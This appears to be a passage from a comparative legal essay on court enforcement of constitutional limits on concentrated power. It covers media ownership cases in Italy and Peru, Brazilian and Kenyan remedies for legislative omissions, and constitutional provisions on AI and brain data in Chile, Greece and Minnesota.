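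Di Stefano sued, and the Italian courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In January 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow a country to license a broadcaster and then leave it without frequencies under rules that protect the incumbents. That December the ministry assigned Europa 7 a single channel. A month later the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, awarded the company €1,041,418 in compensation, according to IRIS, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. After a further agreement on frequencies, Europa 7 began regular broadcasts in October 2010, more than 11 years after it won its license.

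Europa 7 had meanwhile gone to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which ruled in June 2012 that Italy had violated the company's freedom of expression and right to property. Di Stefano had asked for €2 billion. *Italy to pay €10m compensation to Europa 7* (Pekic, 2012) reports that the court awarded €10 million, plus €100,000 for legal fees. The court chose a lump sum because nobody could know what profits a channel that had never existed would have made. It also took into account the company's "prolonged uncertainty in the conduct of its business" (quoted in IRIS). MediaLaws' *Has the never-ending Europa 7 saga finally ended?* notes that Italy had three months to pay.

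In *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in the state's failure to give a licensed company its frequencies. The court's *Information Note no. 153* (2012) files the case under "positive obligations", meaning things a government has to do. Italian taxpayers therefore paid the €10 million, while Mediaset, which was not a party, lost nothing. The judges also declared that a powerful economic or political group must not dominate broadcasting, but only as a statement of principle. Accounts differ on whether they ruled on Berlusconi's dominance. Pekic reports that they left Mediaset's role aside, which is closer to the judgment than the report by the Justice Initiative, an advocacy group, that they found Mediaset's dominance had failed to ensure pluralism.

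The Council of Europe's *Centro Europa 7 S.R.L and Di Stefano v. Italy* credits the case with new rules to protect pluralism. It is hard to say how much the judgment contributed to these rules, since Italy finished switching off analogue television a month later. Rete 4 never had to go off the air and moved to digital along with the other channels.

### How much Berlusconi's office mattered

It clearly mattered that Rete 4's owner was prime minister in December 2003, when his government issued the decree that saved the network from a court deadline. Without a sympathetic majority, Rete 4 would probably have moved to satellite. As prime minister, he also had influence over RAI, his company's main competitor.

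But Berlusconi's time in office explains only part of what happened. He held no office in 1984, when Craxi rescued the networks, or in 1990, when parliament set the limit at three. His opponents wrote the open-ended transition of 1997, and they were in government when Europa 7 won its license in 1999 and for two years afterward. (The Justice Initiative's summary wrongly calls Berlusconi the "then Prime Minister" in its account of the 1999 license.) When they returned to power in 2006, they proposed a stricter law, but their coalition fell before they passed it.

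Luciano Violante, who led the main center-left party in the Chamber of Deputies, offered one explanation there in 2002. He said Berlusconi had received a full guarantee in 1994 that nobody would touch his television stations. If that is accurate, the opposition also preferred to bargain with a man who controlled half of the country's television. The Constitutional Court had cited this kind of influence as a reason to limit ownership, so Berlusconi's power helped him resist the rule meant to curb it. Removing him from government would have solved only part of the problem.

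### The purchase of Epensa

Peru's ban on concentrated media ownership, unlike Italy's, is written into the constitution. Article 61 of the 1993 constitution forbids "exclusivity, monopoly or hoarding" of the press, radio, television and related businesses, directly or indirectly, by the state or private parties. Brazil's constitution has a comparable ban. Alarcón and Cardenas (2025), in *Pluralismo informativo y concentración de la propiedad de los medios*, trace Peru's clause to the military government of Juan Velasco, which expropriated newspapers and took shares in broadcasters. The drafters were therefore thinking largely of the state, but the clause they wrote also binds private parties. Article 61 doesn't define hoarding (*acaparamiento*) or set a percentage limit.

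El Comercio, founded in 1839, is Peru's oldest private newspaper. By 2013 its parent company also controlled the television channels América TV and Canal N. On August 20 of that year, the parent company agreed to buy 54 percent of Epensa and of a sister company from the Agois Banchero family. Epensa published the dailies *Correo*, *Ojo* and *El Bocón*. Peru had no general law requiring approval of mergers at the time, so no agency could block the purchase.

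Alarcón and Cardenas give two sets of market shares. In a 2013 study by an economist at a Lima university, El Comercio had 49 percent of national newspaper sales and Epensa had 29 percent, for a combined 78 percent. The court of first instance used averages for 2007 to 2013, which gave El Comercio 33 percent, Epensa 34 percent and the next competitor, Grupo La República, 29 percent. By those averages, the merged group would have had only 67 percent. But the same court found that the group's share between 2013 and 2023 was between 73 and 80 percent, so El Comercio either grew after the purchase or was already larger than the averages suggest. By any of these figures, the merged group had more than two-thirds of national newspaper sales.

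On November 18, 2013, eight people brought an amparo against the buyers and sellers (Malca Vilchez, *Periodistas vs. Grupo El Comercio*, 2021). They included well-known journalists such as Rosa María Palacios, Augusto Álvarez Rodrich and Mirko Lauer. They asked the court to void the purchase because it violated Article 61 and the public's freedom of expression and information. Lack of standing stops many such cases elsewhere, but these plaintiffs could sue on behalf of a right that the whole public shares. One of them, Gustavo Mohme, also had a business interest, since he was the main shareholder of La República, and his company had brought its own lawsuit (Juzgado Constitucional 4.° de Lima, *Expediente n.º 35583-2013*, 2021).

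El Comercio answered that the purchase was an ordinary exercise of property rights and freedom of contract, and that the state should not interfere. It ran a campaign called "Your right to choose", arguing that readers decide which newspapers succeed. It also said it had designed the deal to protect Epensa's editorial independence by separating commercial and logistical work from journalism. Alarcón and Cardenas are skeptical of this last point because, they say, El Comercio ended up with all of the family's shares.

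### Eleven years in court

Peruvian law treats an amparo as urgent, but the courts left this one undecided for years, and the plaintiffs complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States (OAS). According to an OAS document on their petition, the court had declared the case ready for judgment in May 2015. In *Peru*, a resolution passed in April 2018, the Inter American Press Association noted that the amparo was still unresolved after more than four years, as was La República's lawsuit, and that it had asked the courts twice in 2017 to decide.

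Judge Juan Macedo Cuenca issued the first judgment on June 24, 2021, seven and a half years after the filing. He ruled for the plaintiffs and voided the purchase. Four months later a higher court, the Fourth Civil Chamber of Lima, annulled his ruling because of procedural errors, including one connected with the death of a defendant, and sent the case back for a new judgment. Ghersi (2021) reported this in a column for *Correo*, one of the newspapers that El Comercio had bought.

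By then a plaintiff had died as well, and the court had to appoint a lawyer to represent his interests. In April 2022 it chose one from a legal advocacy group that it had earlier refused to admit to the case. The defendants appealed the appointment, and then appealed two rulings, in November 2022 and April 2023, that rejected their objections to it.

The court of first instance ruled for the plaintiffs again on July 18, 2023, in *Resolución n.° 71* (2023). It gave freedom of expression more weight than freedom of contract. Since Article 61 doesn't define hoarding, the judge drew on international law, above all Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, which forbids indirect restrictions on expression, including by private parties. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had warned in a 1985 opinion that media monopolies or oligopolies could restrict expression in this way. The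 judge voided the purchase and urged Congress and the executive to regulate media concentration, cross-ownership and ownership transparency.

The defendants' appeals fill several pages of Corte Superior de Justicia de Lima's *Expediente N°35583-2013-0-1801-JR-CI-04* (2024). Some of their points were good:

- No Peruvian law, and no international one, defined media hoarding, so the companies could not have known that the purchase was illegal. The judge himself had acknowledged that no statute prohibited it.
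- He had not defined the relevant market. Newspapers compete for readers and also for advertisers, and a company may dominate one of these markets and not the other.
- New newspapers, *Exitosa* and *Karibeña*, had entered since 2013, which suggests that entry was not very difficult.
- Nobody had shown that the purchase led to censorship, distorted news or pressure on a columnist.
- Ten years had passed, the companies had been reorganized and some assets now belonged to others. The judgment did not explain how to take them apart.

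The argument about new entrants is the weakest, because El Comercio's share stayed above 70 percent despite them. The censorship argument is harder to answer. Alarcón and Cardenas report that none of the journalists who signed the lawsuit worked for El Comercio's media again, and that América TV's main news program dismissed its team during the 2021 election campaign. These facts about a powerful owner are worrying, but El Comercio controlled América TV years before it bought Epensa, so they don't show what the purchase changed.

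On July 8, 2024, the Fourth Civil Chamber reversed the judgment. It agreed that the media shouldn't all belong to one owner, but held that the plaintiffs needed to show that the group's position across newspapers, television and digital media actually prevented people from exercising their freedoms. It found no violation because Peruvians could still get information and opinions from many outlets. Including television and digital media in the market is reasonable now that few people buy newspapers, but it doesn't obviously favor a company that also owned a leading television channel. The judges left it to the plaintiffs to measure the effect.

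The court also withdrew the appeal to Congress because it thought Article 61 needed no further regulation. Oddly, it treated the clause as complete enough to work without a statute, yet required the plaintiffs to prove harm. Only a statute could have made that proof unnecessary, for instance by setting a maximum share.

The 2024 ruling appears to be the last in the case. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal can review the denial of an amparo, but in July 2024 the newspaper *La República* reported that the court process was over, and one of the plaintiffs spoke of taking the case to an international court.

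Control of the group eventually changed through a sale. Mendoza's *El Comercio Peru Sale Shifts Media Control* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 79 shareholders agreed to sell 62.95 percent of El Comercio for between $50 million and $100 million, subject to approval by Indecopi, the competition agency. A judge temporarily blocked the deal but lifted the injunction in October as excessive, according to Gestión's *Poder Judicial deja sin efecto medida cautelar que impedía venta del Grupo* (2026). That dispute seems to have been connected with an arbitration, not with Article 61. On October 22, the businessman Emilio Rodríguez Larraín and the company Inversiones Newscorp acquired the shares (Grupo de Diarios América's *Se concreta operación de compra del Grupo El Comercio* (2026)), and in early November El Comercio (2026) announced a new board with Rodríguez Larraín as chair.

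The new owners promised to preserve the group's editorial independence. In *¿Quiénes realmente han comprado El Comercio?*, Lauer (2026), who had sued the company 13 years earlier, still expected significant changes. The sale transferred control to new owners without breaking up the group.

### Correcting a law or suing an owner

The Italian process took longer overall than the Peruvian one, although each step was faster. Whenever the Constitutional Court struck down a rule, it lost effect immediately. But parliament then replaced it with another that had the same effect, and the Court generally cannot review a law until a judge in another case refers a question to it. Berlusconi kept three networks for the eight years between the 1994 and 2002 rulings. In Peru, the courts had only one purchase to judge and the legislature did not interfere, but the plaintiffs waited nearly 11 years for a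 final decision, mostly because of delays and procedural disputes within the courts.

The Italian judges also had far less to establish. They compared a number in a statute with a constitutional principle and concluded that three networks were too many, without finding that Berlusconi had slanted the news or harmed a competitor. Europa 7 likewise had to show only that it had a license and no frequencies. The Peruvian plaintiffs had to persuade judges to choose a market, decide what share of it was too much, and connect one purchase to a loss of pluralism. They succeeded twice in the court of first instance, which accepted that concentration is itself the harm. The appeal judges did not accept this, and Article 61 did not require them to.

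Voiding a contract looks like the stronger remedy, because it acts on the owner and needs no new law, but it works well only if it comes quickly. Nothing kept El Comercio and Epensa apart while the case went on, and by 2023 the court was trying to undo a sale between companies that no longer existed in the same form. An order in 2013 to run them separately until judgment would have made the later ruling much easier to carry out. Peru's 2021 merger law partly fills this gap, since Indecopi can now examine a large purchase before the companies combine. Italy's Constitutional Court could void the law that protected Rete 4, but only a minister could give the frequencies to Europa 7, and for most of the decade the minister worked for Rete 4's owner.

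## Brazil and Kenya: what courts did when legislatures stayed silent

Judges in Italy and Peru could urge their parliaments to write better rules but could not force them to. Brazil's 1988 constitution left many subjects to later laws. Its drafters expected that the legislature might not pass some of them, so they also created two court procedures for challenging such omissions.

In Brazil, anyone who cannot exercise a constitutional right because the law that should regulate it is missing can apply for a writ of injunction (*mandado de injunção*), and a union can apply for its members. The direct action for unconstitutionality by omission (ADO, its Portuguese initials) goes to the Supreme Federal Court (STF) and needs no injured claimant. Only those on a constitutional list can bring one, but the list includes any party with a seat in Congress, so a small opposition party can sue where an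 American court would find no standing. If the STF finds an omission, it notifies the body responsible. The constitution gives an administrative agency 30 days to act but sets no deadline or penalty for Congress.

The text doesn't settle how far judges may go beyond that notice. In different cases the STF has declared Congress in default, set it a deadline, and written an interim rule itself. Each remedy takes more power from the legislature than the one before. Kenya's constitution goes further by providing for the dissolution of Parliament.

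### The interest-rate cap

Article 192 of the Brazilian constitution originally capped real interest rates at 12 percent a year. *O Complô* (Zaneti, 2024) reprints the text, which counted commissions and all other charges for credit toward the limit and defined charging above that limit as the crime of usury. It looked like a rule a judge could apply.

Within days of the constitution taking effect, President José Sarney approved a legal opinion that the cap needed a further law, and banks carried on as before. A left-wing party challenged the opinion, but the STF upheld it in March 1991 over four dissents. The court reasoned mainly that Article 192 left the whole financial system to a future complementary law, a type of statute that needs an absolute majority in each house, and that the cap could not take effect separately from that law. It added that nobody had defined "real interest".

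Real interest is what remains after inflation, so the rate depends on how one measures inflation. Brazilian prices rose about tenfold in 1988. Suppose one index put inflation at 1,000 percent and another at 900 percent. A loan at 1,132 percent would cost exactly 12 percent in real terms by the first index and 23 percent by the second, so it would be legal under the first and criminal under the second.

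This was a real gap, but a court could have filled it. Brazilians had adjusted debts by official price indexes for decades, and the STF could have chosen one, as the Philippine court later chose a meaning for "capital". The judges may have cared more about the likely consequences. A 12 percent ceiling would have applied to every lender in Brazil, and for several years after 1994 the central bank kept real rates well above that level to hold down inflation. *A verdade do mercado e os juros na Constituição de 1988* (Laurindo and Heinen, 2021) also considers politics and economic ideas, as well as legal doctrine, to explain why Sarney and the court denied the cap any effect.

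The cap did not protect borrowers. Pozza, then a judge in southern Brazil, reported in *A limitação das taxas de juros* that bank charges often exceeded 100 percent a year after inflation. The courts also did not apply an older usury decree to banks, and Almeida (2003) complained that the 1991 ruling let them charge "astronomical" rates. Borrowers then asked for writs of injunction. The STF declared Congress in default but would not apply the cap for the borrowers.

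Congress repealed the cap by constitutional amendment in May 2003. An amendment takes three-fifths of each house, so deleting the cap required a larger majority than defining it would have. Five years later the STF issued a binding precedent, *Súmula Vinculante n. 7*, the subject of Oya (2008), which confirmed that the cap had always depended on a complementary law. The precedent ended the remaining claims over old loans.

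### Declarations: the wealth tax and the media ban

The constitution also gives the federal government the power to tax "great fortunes", again under a complementary law. Congress never created this tax. In 2019 the Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL), a small left-wing party, brought an ADO, which the prosecutor general opposed. The Procuradoria-Geral da República's *Parecer AJCONST/PGR Nº 182373/2020* (2020) argued that using a power to tax is optional, so Congress's decision not to use it is not an omission.

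On November 6, 2025, the STF ruled for PSOL by seven votes to one, but it only declared Congress in default. According to Vilbert (2025), in *Informativo Estratégico STF 1198*, the court relied partly on a 2000 amendment that had promised the revenue to an anti-poverty fund, so the lack of the tax also weakened social rights. But it held that judges could not set a deadline or dictate the law's content, because the tax raised hard economic questions and might drive capital abroad. Brazil was also trying to coordinate such taxes through the G20 group of large economies.

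Justice Luiz Fux dissented because he thought Congress had made a choice that judges should respect. There is good evidence that it had made one, since in October 2024 the lower house voted down a tax on fortunes above 10 million reais by 262 votes to 136. Justice Flávio Dino, who wanted a 24-month deadline, answered that Congress should repeal the clause if it didn't want the tax, and that bills which never come to a vote don't cure an omission. Dino's argument is less convincing here than it would be against a legislature that ignored a command, because the clause says who may create the tax and doesn't plainly order anyone to do so. Fux also asked what practical result his colleagues expected from declaring an omission without setting a time limit.

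Little had happened a year after the ruling. On November 13, 2026, deputies from President Lula's Workers' Party and its allies filed a bill to create the tax. Yano (2026), in *PT propõe taxar dividendos em 15% e tributar LCI, LCA e fortunas*, reports that it would apply each year to net wealth above 15 million reais, starting at 0.7 percent and rising to 3 percent above 200 million. Taxpayers could subtract the property and vehicle taxes they had paid on the same assets. More than 80 deputies backed the package that includes the bill, but a complementary law needs 257 votes in the lower house. The ruling may not have prompted the bill, since Yano connects the bill with an argument over how to balance the budget.

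The STF has done even less with the ban on media monopolies. Under Article 220, the media "may not, directly or indirectly, be the object of monopoly or oligopoly". The court quoted this passage in *RE 1070522 / PE* (2023), a case about minimum amounts of local programming on radio. The passage covers private owners and doesn't mention a future law, but it also doesn't specify what market share makes an oligopoly. A military-era decree of 1967 limited one owner to ten television stations, and a new law raised the limit to 20 in January 2024. The limit doesn't count independent affiliates that broadcast a network's programs. Berlusconi used a similar gap to build his networks in Italy.

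In 2010 unions and PSOL brought omission actions over the missing media law. The first, by federations of journalists and broadcasting workers, seems to have failed over who was entitled to sue. The free-expression group ARTIGO 19 (2017) submitted a brief in PSOL's action, ADO 10. A related case, ADPF 379, concerns broadcasting licenses held by companies with politicians as partners. Intervozes (2021), a media-reform group, was still asking the STF to decide it, and reported that the government had approved more such licenses while the case was pending. The court has never defined a media oligopoly or ordered an owner to sell anything.

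An omission action is poorly suited to this ban because some ownership rules already exist. The judges would first have to find those rules inadequate, and Congress can reply that adequacy is a political question. The counterargument is that the constitution bans oligopoly outright, and a limit on station licenses cannot enforce that ban if a network can reach the whole country through stations owned by others.

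### Deadlines

Three weeks before the wealth-tax ruling, the STF had taken a firmer line on automation. The 1988 constitution gives workers a right to protection from automation, as provided by law, but Congress had never passed a general law on it. In *ADO 73 / DF* (2025), the justices unanimously found a legislative omission and gave Congress 24 months, until about late 2027, to act. That February, they had set the same period in *ADO 85* (2025), on workers' participation in the management of companies.

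A court-imposed deadline interferes with a legislature's control of its own agenda. The text of Brazil's constitution also seems to weigh against one, since it gives agencies 30 days to act but sets no limit for Congress. In *ADO 74* (2024), on extra pay for arduous work, the STF responded to this objection by setting a period of 18 months but calling it a "reasonable time parameter" rather than a deadline imposed on Congress. That answers the objection by making the deadline much less binding.

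A deadline has more effect if the court says what will happen if the legislature misses it. In March 1991, the same month as the interest-rate ruling, the STF considered the case of a man whom secret air force orders had kept out of civil aviation under the dictatorship. The constitution promised such people compensation under a law that Congress hadn't passed. The court gave Congress 60 days to pass it and said that if Congress didn't, the man could sue the government for damages under ordinary law.

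The STF tried the same approach on a larger scale in 2023. It gave Congress until June 30, 2025 to redistribute the lower house's seats according to the states' current populations. If Congress missed the deadline, the electoral court would do it. Unlike the declarations on interest rates, this threat got Congress to pass a bill, days before the deadline. But legislators protected their own seats by raising the total from 513 to 531 instead of taking seats from any state. Lula vetoed the bill, and the STF then put off the redistribution, agreeing to keep the old distribution for the 2026 election.

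The 2026 Philippine writ of mandamus falls between a declaration and a deadline, because it orders Congress to act but sets no date.

### Interim rules

The STF's most effective response to a legislative omission concerned public servants' right to strike. The constitution grants this right within limits set by law, but Congress never set the limits. In 1994 the STF declared an omission, but Congress still did not act. Three more unions then applied for writs of injunction, representing police officers in the state of Espírito Santo, teachers in the city of João Pessoa and court employees in the state of Pará.

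On October 25, 2007, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) ruled for the three unions. Until Congress acted, public servants could strike under the 1989 law for private-sector workers, to the extent that it suited public services. The ruling covered the whole public sector, not just the three unions. Justice Ricardo Lewandowski would have applied only that law's general principles.

The separation-of-powers objection is most direct here, because a court that sets a rule for millions of people who were not in court is in effect legislating. The majority answered that after 19 years, refusing to act would itself deny the right. Congress could also replace the rule at any time. This is a good answer for a right that people can't use without some rule, but it is less reassuring given that a temporary rule can last indefinitely. Congress still had not passed a strike law for public servants 18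 years after the ruling, and the STF had continued to make the policy. In 2016 it held that agencies should normally dock strikers' pay. In 2017 it ruled that police officers may not strike at all, which took away what the union from Espírito Santo had won.

A 2016 Brazilian statute on the writ of injunction wrote the courts' method into law. A court first gives the legislature a reasonable deadline to act. If the legislature misses it, the court sets the conditions under which people can exercise the right. The court can skip the deadline if the legislature already missed one in an earlier case.

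Interim rules can also burden private people, which matters for any limit on private power. In 2019 the STF found that Congress had failed to protect gay and transgender people, and it applied the criminal law on racism to homophobia and transphobia pending a statute from Congress. Lewandowski and Justice Dias Toffoli agreed that Congress had failed to act but objected that only a legislature can create crimes. The majority replied that it was not creating a crime but interpreting the word "racism", which was already in the constitution and the statute, though even people who welcome the result may find that reply strained.

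A more recent case, ADO 87, was about who holds public office. The constitution requires state audit courts to reserve seats for a career auditor and a public prosecutor. The state of Bahia had not complied after 37 years. According to *Informativo Estratégico STF 1209* (2026), the STF wrote a transition rule because waiting for seats to fall vacant could have taken decades.

In the strike and homophobia cases, the STF could extend an existing statute. It has no equally good model for the media ban. Brazil's competition law presumes that a company is dominant once it controls 20 percent of a market, and a court could borrow that number. But the law punishes companies for abusing a dominant position and allows them to reach one by being more efficient. If judges used the threshold as an ownership ceiling, they would be making a policy that Congress had not chosen for any industry.

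### Dissolving Kenya's Parliament

Kenya's 2010 constitution provides that no more than two-thirds of the members of an elective public body may be of the same gender. It includes a method for meeting this limit in county assemblies, which has been used since 2013: after an election, parties fill extra seats until the assembly complies. For the National Assembly, the constitution reserves 47 seats for women but leaves Parliament to decide how to make up the rest. The assembly has 349 members apart from the speaker, so at least 117 have to be women. After the 2022 election, a little over 80 were.

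In 2012 Kenya's Supreme Court advised that Parliament had until August 2015 to pass the law needed to put the gender rule into effect. As the deadline approached, Parliament gave itself another year. In 2015 a High Court judge, Mumbi Ngugi, gave Parliament 40 days, according to The Standard's *MPs escape the sack over gender rule*. In March 2017 a second judge, John Mativo, gave it 60 days and said that if it failed again, any Kenyan could petition the chief justice to have it dissolved. The main proposals required a constitutional amendment, which needed 233 votes. In February 2019 only 174 members turned up, too few to hold the vote.

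Mativo relied on Article 261, which sets out a procedure for laws that the constitution requires Parliament to pass by a certain date. Anyone may go to the High Court if Parliament misses the date. The court can order Parliament and the attorney general to see that the law passes within a set period. If it still doesn't pass, the chief justice "shall advise" the president to dissolve Parliament, and the president "shall dissolve" it. The new Parliament then has to pass the law, and the same procedure applies again if it fails.

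Chief Justice David Maraga gave that advice to President Uhuru Kenyatta in September 2020. The High Court suspended it within days, Kenyatta did not act on it, and Parliament served out its term until the 2022 election.

On June 5, 2026, five High Court judges quashed Maraga's advice to dissolve Parliament. People Daily's *Court declares CJ’s advisory to dissolve Parliament premature* (2026) reports that the judges found he had acted too soon because the required transmission to the attorney general and Parliament had not taken place. Capital FM (2026) adds that they did not think the advice could compel the president to dissolve Parliament. That is hard to reconcile with the words "shall dissolve", unless the judges meant only that defective advice is not binding. Legalbrief's *Court clarifies CJ's advisory on Parliament's dissolution* (2026) interprets the decision as a warning to legislators,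 since it confirms that a chief justice who follows the correct steps must advise dissolution.

Dissolution is a harsh penalty. Members who voted for the law lose their seats along with those who stayed away, and the country has to pay for an early election. Dissolution can also remove a Parliament elected after the court order was made. Mativo addressed his order to legislators whose term ended in 2017, while Maraga's advice would have removed their successors. An unelected judge also has a part in the decision. The defense is that Kenyans approved this penalty in the 2010 referendum. Unlike an interim rule, it doesn't put judges in charge of policy, because voters choose the next Parliament and can reelect the same members if they don't care about the rule.

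That defense answers the separation-of-powers objection fairly well, but dissolution is so severe that judges have reason to look closely for procedural mistakes, and a president has reason to wait for their ruling. The Parliament that Maraga wanted to dissolve had been gone for almost four years when the court ruled. Dissolution is the strongest of the four remedies on paper, yet it has added no women to the National Assembly, while Brazil's interim rule gave most public servants a usable right to strike on the day of the judgment.

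The 2026 judges held that the March 2017 order to legislate remains valid, and People Daily's *How court’s ruling on Maraga’s advisory revives Parliament gender rule law push* (2026) describes a renewed campaign for a law. Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027, so even if campaigners restart the procedure now, the current Parliament could easily finish its term before the chief justice has to decide whether to advise dissolution again.

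## Constitutional provisions on AI and brain data: Chile, Greece and American proposals

Brazil and Kenya adopted their constitutions before AI was a political issue. Since 2021, lawmakers and campaigners in Chile, Greece and the United States have drafted constitutional provisions specifically about new technology. Chile adopted one, and its Supreme Court has cited it in a ruling against a company. The Greek and American texts are still proposals. Many of their supporters worry about the power of technology companies, so one might expect at least one text to limit how much AI a single owner can control.

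### Brain data in Chile

In October 2021 Chile added a paragraph to Article 19(1) of its constitution, which guarantees life and physical and mental integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their integrity. It also requires a law to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator and physician, promoted the amendment together with the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who feared that companies would learn to read and influence people's thoughts. A companion bill would have supplied the details, but Congress had not passed it when the first case under the amendment reached the Supreme Court.

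Girardi brought that case himself. In March 2022, just after leaving the Senate, he received an Insight, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, sold by the San Francisco company Emotiv. He set up an account, accepted the terms and used the free version, which stored his recordings in Emotiv's cloud but didn't let him export them without a paid license. He complained that the company kept users' data for research even after they closed their accounts, and that somebody could hack the data, sell it or trace it back to him. Emotiv answered that he had consented and that it used the data for research only after removing information that identified him.

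Girardi sued Emotiv through the *recurso de protección*, Chile's version of the amparo, which people can use against companies as well as the state. An appeals court rejected the claim. On August 9, 2023, in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, the Supreme Court reversed and found that Emotiv had violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy.

The court relied heavily on ordinary statutes. Chile's data protection law of 1999 gives people a right to have their data deleted, and a 2006 law on research with human subjects requires their express and informed consent. The court held that agreeing to use a headset isn't consent to take part in research, and that removing names from the data doesn't make up for the lack of consent. It also cited international declarations on science and bioethics. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the device, and told the health and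 customs authorities to make sure the sale of the headset complied with Chilean rules.

The amendment probably did not decide the case. The constitution already protected mental integrity before 2021, and its privacy clause has expressly covered personal data since 2018. Under those provisions and the two statutes, a judge could have ordered the deletion of heart-rate data from a fitness watch on much the same reasoning. The appeals court could also have relied on the amendment, but it ruled for Emotiv. The Supreme Court seems to have treated brain data as especially sensitive and read the other laws strictly because of the amendment, even though the amendment's text leaves regulation to the legislature.

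Girardi's case was also easier than a challenge to concentrated control would be. The data came from his own brain, so he clearly had standing. The court could order his recordings deleted without deciding how much data a company may hold in total. Emotiv could keep every other user's recordings and go on selling headsets if it followed the rules.

### Greece's sentence on AI

In 2026, Greece's governing party, New Democracy, proposed a constitutional clause on AI as part of a wide revision. It would require little more than that artificial intelligence "serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", so that people reduce its risks and make use of its advantages. The party's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026), a draft dated May 7, had the same sentence but left open whether it belonged in Article 5, on personal liberty, in Article 5A, on access to information, or in a new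 Article 5B. The parliamentary committee chose a new article, but its official report of July 20, the Hellenic Parliament's *Έκθεση της Επιτροπής Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026), proposes the sentence only as the "direction" of the change.

A revision of the Greek constitution needs the approval of two successive parliaments, with an election between them. One must approve it by three-fifths of all members, or 180 of 300, and the other by at least 151 votes. The present Parliament votes twice on each clause. It backed the AI clause by 161 to 94 in July 2026, with 39 members answering "present", and by 161 to 95 in September, with 37 answering "present", according to Skai's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). No clause in the package reached 180, so the AI clause goes forward but will need 180 votes in the next Parliament, which must be elected by mid-2027.

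*Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (News.gr, 2026) reported that the opposition had refused to give the government any consent. This was a sensible tactic, since if the clause had won 180 votes now, a bare majority after the election could have written the final version alone. Skai saw room for agreement on clauses where many members had voted "present", which isn't a vote against. On AI, the government was 19 votes short, about half the number who voted "present", but those members' parties may have more or fewer seats after the election.

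As written, the sentence is a statement of purpose and fails the self-execution test. It places a duty on artificial intelligence, which nobody can sue, and doesn't identify the company, ministry or official who has to comply. It doesn't give anyone a right or prohibit any particular act, such as buying another data center.

Greek courts have, however, given strong effect to general constitutional language before. Article 24 makes protection of the environment a duty of the state, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, has used it for decades to block projects, often without waiting for detailed legislation. Greek judges must also refuse to apply any statute that violates the constitution. So a court might use the AI clause to strike down something such as a welfare algorithm that nobody can challenge. It would have more trouble using the clause against a company, because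 Article 25 applies constitutional rights between private parties where they suit such relations, and the AI clause doesn't create a right.

Evripidis Stylianidis, the majority's rapporteur, writes in the committee report that the new article adopts all the principles of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. He also describes a proposal for an independent authority and says that people should be able to enforce their rights in court. None of this is in the sentence that Parliament voted on. But he says that the present Parliament decides only what to change, and the next one decides how. The final text could therefore still include the authority and the enforceable rights if enough parties agree.

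The Associated Press' *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026) presents the Greek clause as part of a plan to protect future generations. In another version of its coverage, the Associated Press reports that some Greek constitutional experts want the law to require AI to serve democracy, because large private platforms now have enough data and power to escape effective public oversight. Their concern is concentrated control, but the proposed wording mentions neither companies nor democracy. Prokopis Pavlopoulos, a former president of Greece and honorary law professor, was more skeptical of the whole package. He called its redundancies a corrosive flaw in *Το σύνδρομο των πλεονασμών* (2026), a speech to lawyers in Nafplio.

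The AI sentence in particular can fairly be called redundant, since the EU's AI Act already binds companies and public bodies in Greece. The Hellenic Parliament's *Έκθεση επί του νομοσχεδίου «Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689»* describes a 49-article bill to apply that act. The detailed rules will come from these laws whether or not Greece changes its constitution.

Konstantinos Komaitis, who works on digital governance at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in To Vima that a vague mention of AI would be "hollow symbolism". He would give citizens a way to contest automated decisions, make human officials answerable for them, and require independent audits and checks for bias. A court could apply some of these provisions directly, particularly the right to contest a decision. Komaitis also worries that the state's reliance on privately controlled code moves power away from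 elected representatives. His proposals would make that power more accountable, but the same few companies could still supply all of the systems.

### Minnesota's SF 4114

In the United States, Minnesota's SF 4114 proposed amending the state constitution to say that "artificial intelligence does not have the right to free speech". The bill, introduced in the state Senate on March 4, 2026, would have put the amendment to voters that November. A bipartisan group presented it alongside bills to keep minors from using chatbots and to make businesses disclose when a customer is talking to one (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*).

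Senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, argued that free speech protects human beings and that AI programs are platforms people build. She pointed to a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida teenager, in which Character.AI claimed free-speech protection for its chatbot's words. The federal court did not accept that defense, and the parties later settled. Maye Quade wanted to prevent companies from using Minnesota's constitution to make the same defense.

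John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that AI is a tool, like a camera or a printing press, and that the people who make and use it keep their rights. The proposal is unclear on this point, so if a campaign volunteer drafts a leaflet with a chatbot, a court could treat the leaflet as the volunteer's speech or as the AI's.

Kevin Frazier made a longer case against the amendment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that state constitutions exist to add to federal liberties, as Florida does with a right to privacy and 24 states do with a right to hunt and fish, and that Minnesota would be using its constitution to take a liberty away. This oversimplifies the history, because some state constitutions also restrict what people can do. Those of Texas and Washington, for instance, ban monopolies, and Washington's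 ban restricts private companies directly.

Frazier's better argument is that the First Amendment would still apply, so the proposal had little chance of being enforced even if voters adopted it. He also called it a flagrant violation of the federal Constitution. That goes too far, because a state's constitution may protect speech less than the First Amendment does, as long as the state still obeys the First Amendment. But the amendment would have almost no effect, because removing AI from the state's free-speech clause would leave companies with the federal defense they already use. Character.AI relied on the federal Constitution, and Minnesota's supreme court held in 1999 that the state clause gives no broader protection than the federal one.

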